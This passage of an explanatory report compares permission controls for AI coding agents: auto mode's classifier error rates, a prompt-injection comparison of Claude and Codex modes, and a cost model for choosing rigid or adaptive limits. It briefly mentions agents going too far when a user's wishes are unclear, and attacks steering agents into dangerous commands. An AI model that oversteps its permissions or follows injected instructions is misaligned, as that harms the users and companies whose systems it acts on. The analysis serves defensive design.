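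How much a wrong block disrupts the work depends on what happens next. If every wrong block ended the session, an error rate of 0.4% would end about 18% of sessions with 50 tool calls, and using the fast filter alone would end about 99%. Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

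In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Using both checks would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the total to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped in this experiment, so the comparison covers only safety.

Anthropic also reports that customers' teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. These teams chose to adopt it, and they may already have been more productive or more enthusiastic about agents. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on several plans. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

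Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers similar choices, including Auto-review and Full Access modes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July 2026, using 72 prompt-injection scenarios run ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of runs with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

Auto mode can't have contributed much to that last result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks switched off. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Anthropic doesn't report task utility for any of the modes in this comparison.

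### Rigid and adaptive limits

A fixed limit, such as blocking a network address or withholding permission to delete tables, works the same way every time. A company can check it before the agent starts, and it still holds if an attacker has manipulated the agent or the agent has misunderstood its task. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for fixed limits on files, networks and the execution environment, instead of relying only on permission prompts or safeguards in the model.

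Supporters of adaptive limits reply that nobody can write fixed rules for every legitimate case. The blocked payment in *aiAuthZ* was a normal one that the rule's writers hadn't anticipated. People who are blocked too often may also turn the restrictions off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. For those users, a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is much better than no checks.

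Supporters of rigid limits can answer that a company doesn't have to let employees switch protection off, and Claude Code lets administrators fix the permission mode for everyone. They can also object that a classifier makes its worst mistakes when the user's wishes are unclear, which is also when agents tend to go too far. The best response from supporters of adaptive limits is that human reviewers fail in those cases too, and Anthropic's testers missed most clearly dangerous commands.

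The choice depends largely on how much a mistake costs compared with a wrong block. If a share h of requests is harmful, a check misses a share m of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, the expected cost per request is

h · m · L + (1 − h) · f · b,

where L is the loss from a harmful action and b is the cost of a wrong block. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A rigid rule stops all of those but also 10% of harmless requests, while an adaptive check has auto mode's rates of 17% and 0.4%. The two cost the same when L is about 564 times b. If sorting out a wrong block takes five minutes, the rigid rule is worthwhile only against losses greater than about 47 hours of work.

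By this calculation, an adaptive check suits a merge that an administrator can undo in ten minutes. Auto mode similarly allows edits inside a project without review because programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control. Permanently losing the customer table would be far worse than losing 47 hours of work, so a rigid limit is the better choice there. The limit would also barely reduce the agent's usefulness, since the task never requires it to delete the table or its backups.

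Whether an action is reversible can change during a task, so the limits on the agent may have to change too. Anthropic now shows auto mode's classifier whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. A company could allow risky changes to its customer table only after an independent program confirms that last night's backup works and that the agent can't delete it.

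Emails are harder because the task requires them and they can't be unsent. A rigid rule can limit the recipients to customers whose records changed, and the system can hold the messages until all the merges are finished. An adaptive check can then look for one customer's details in another's message, and Priya can approve the messages as a single batch.
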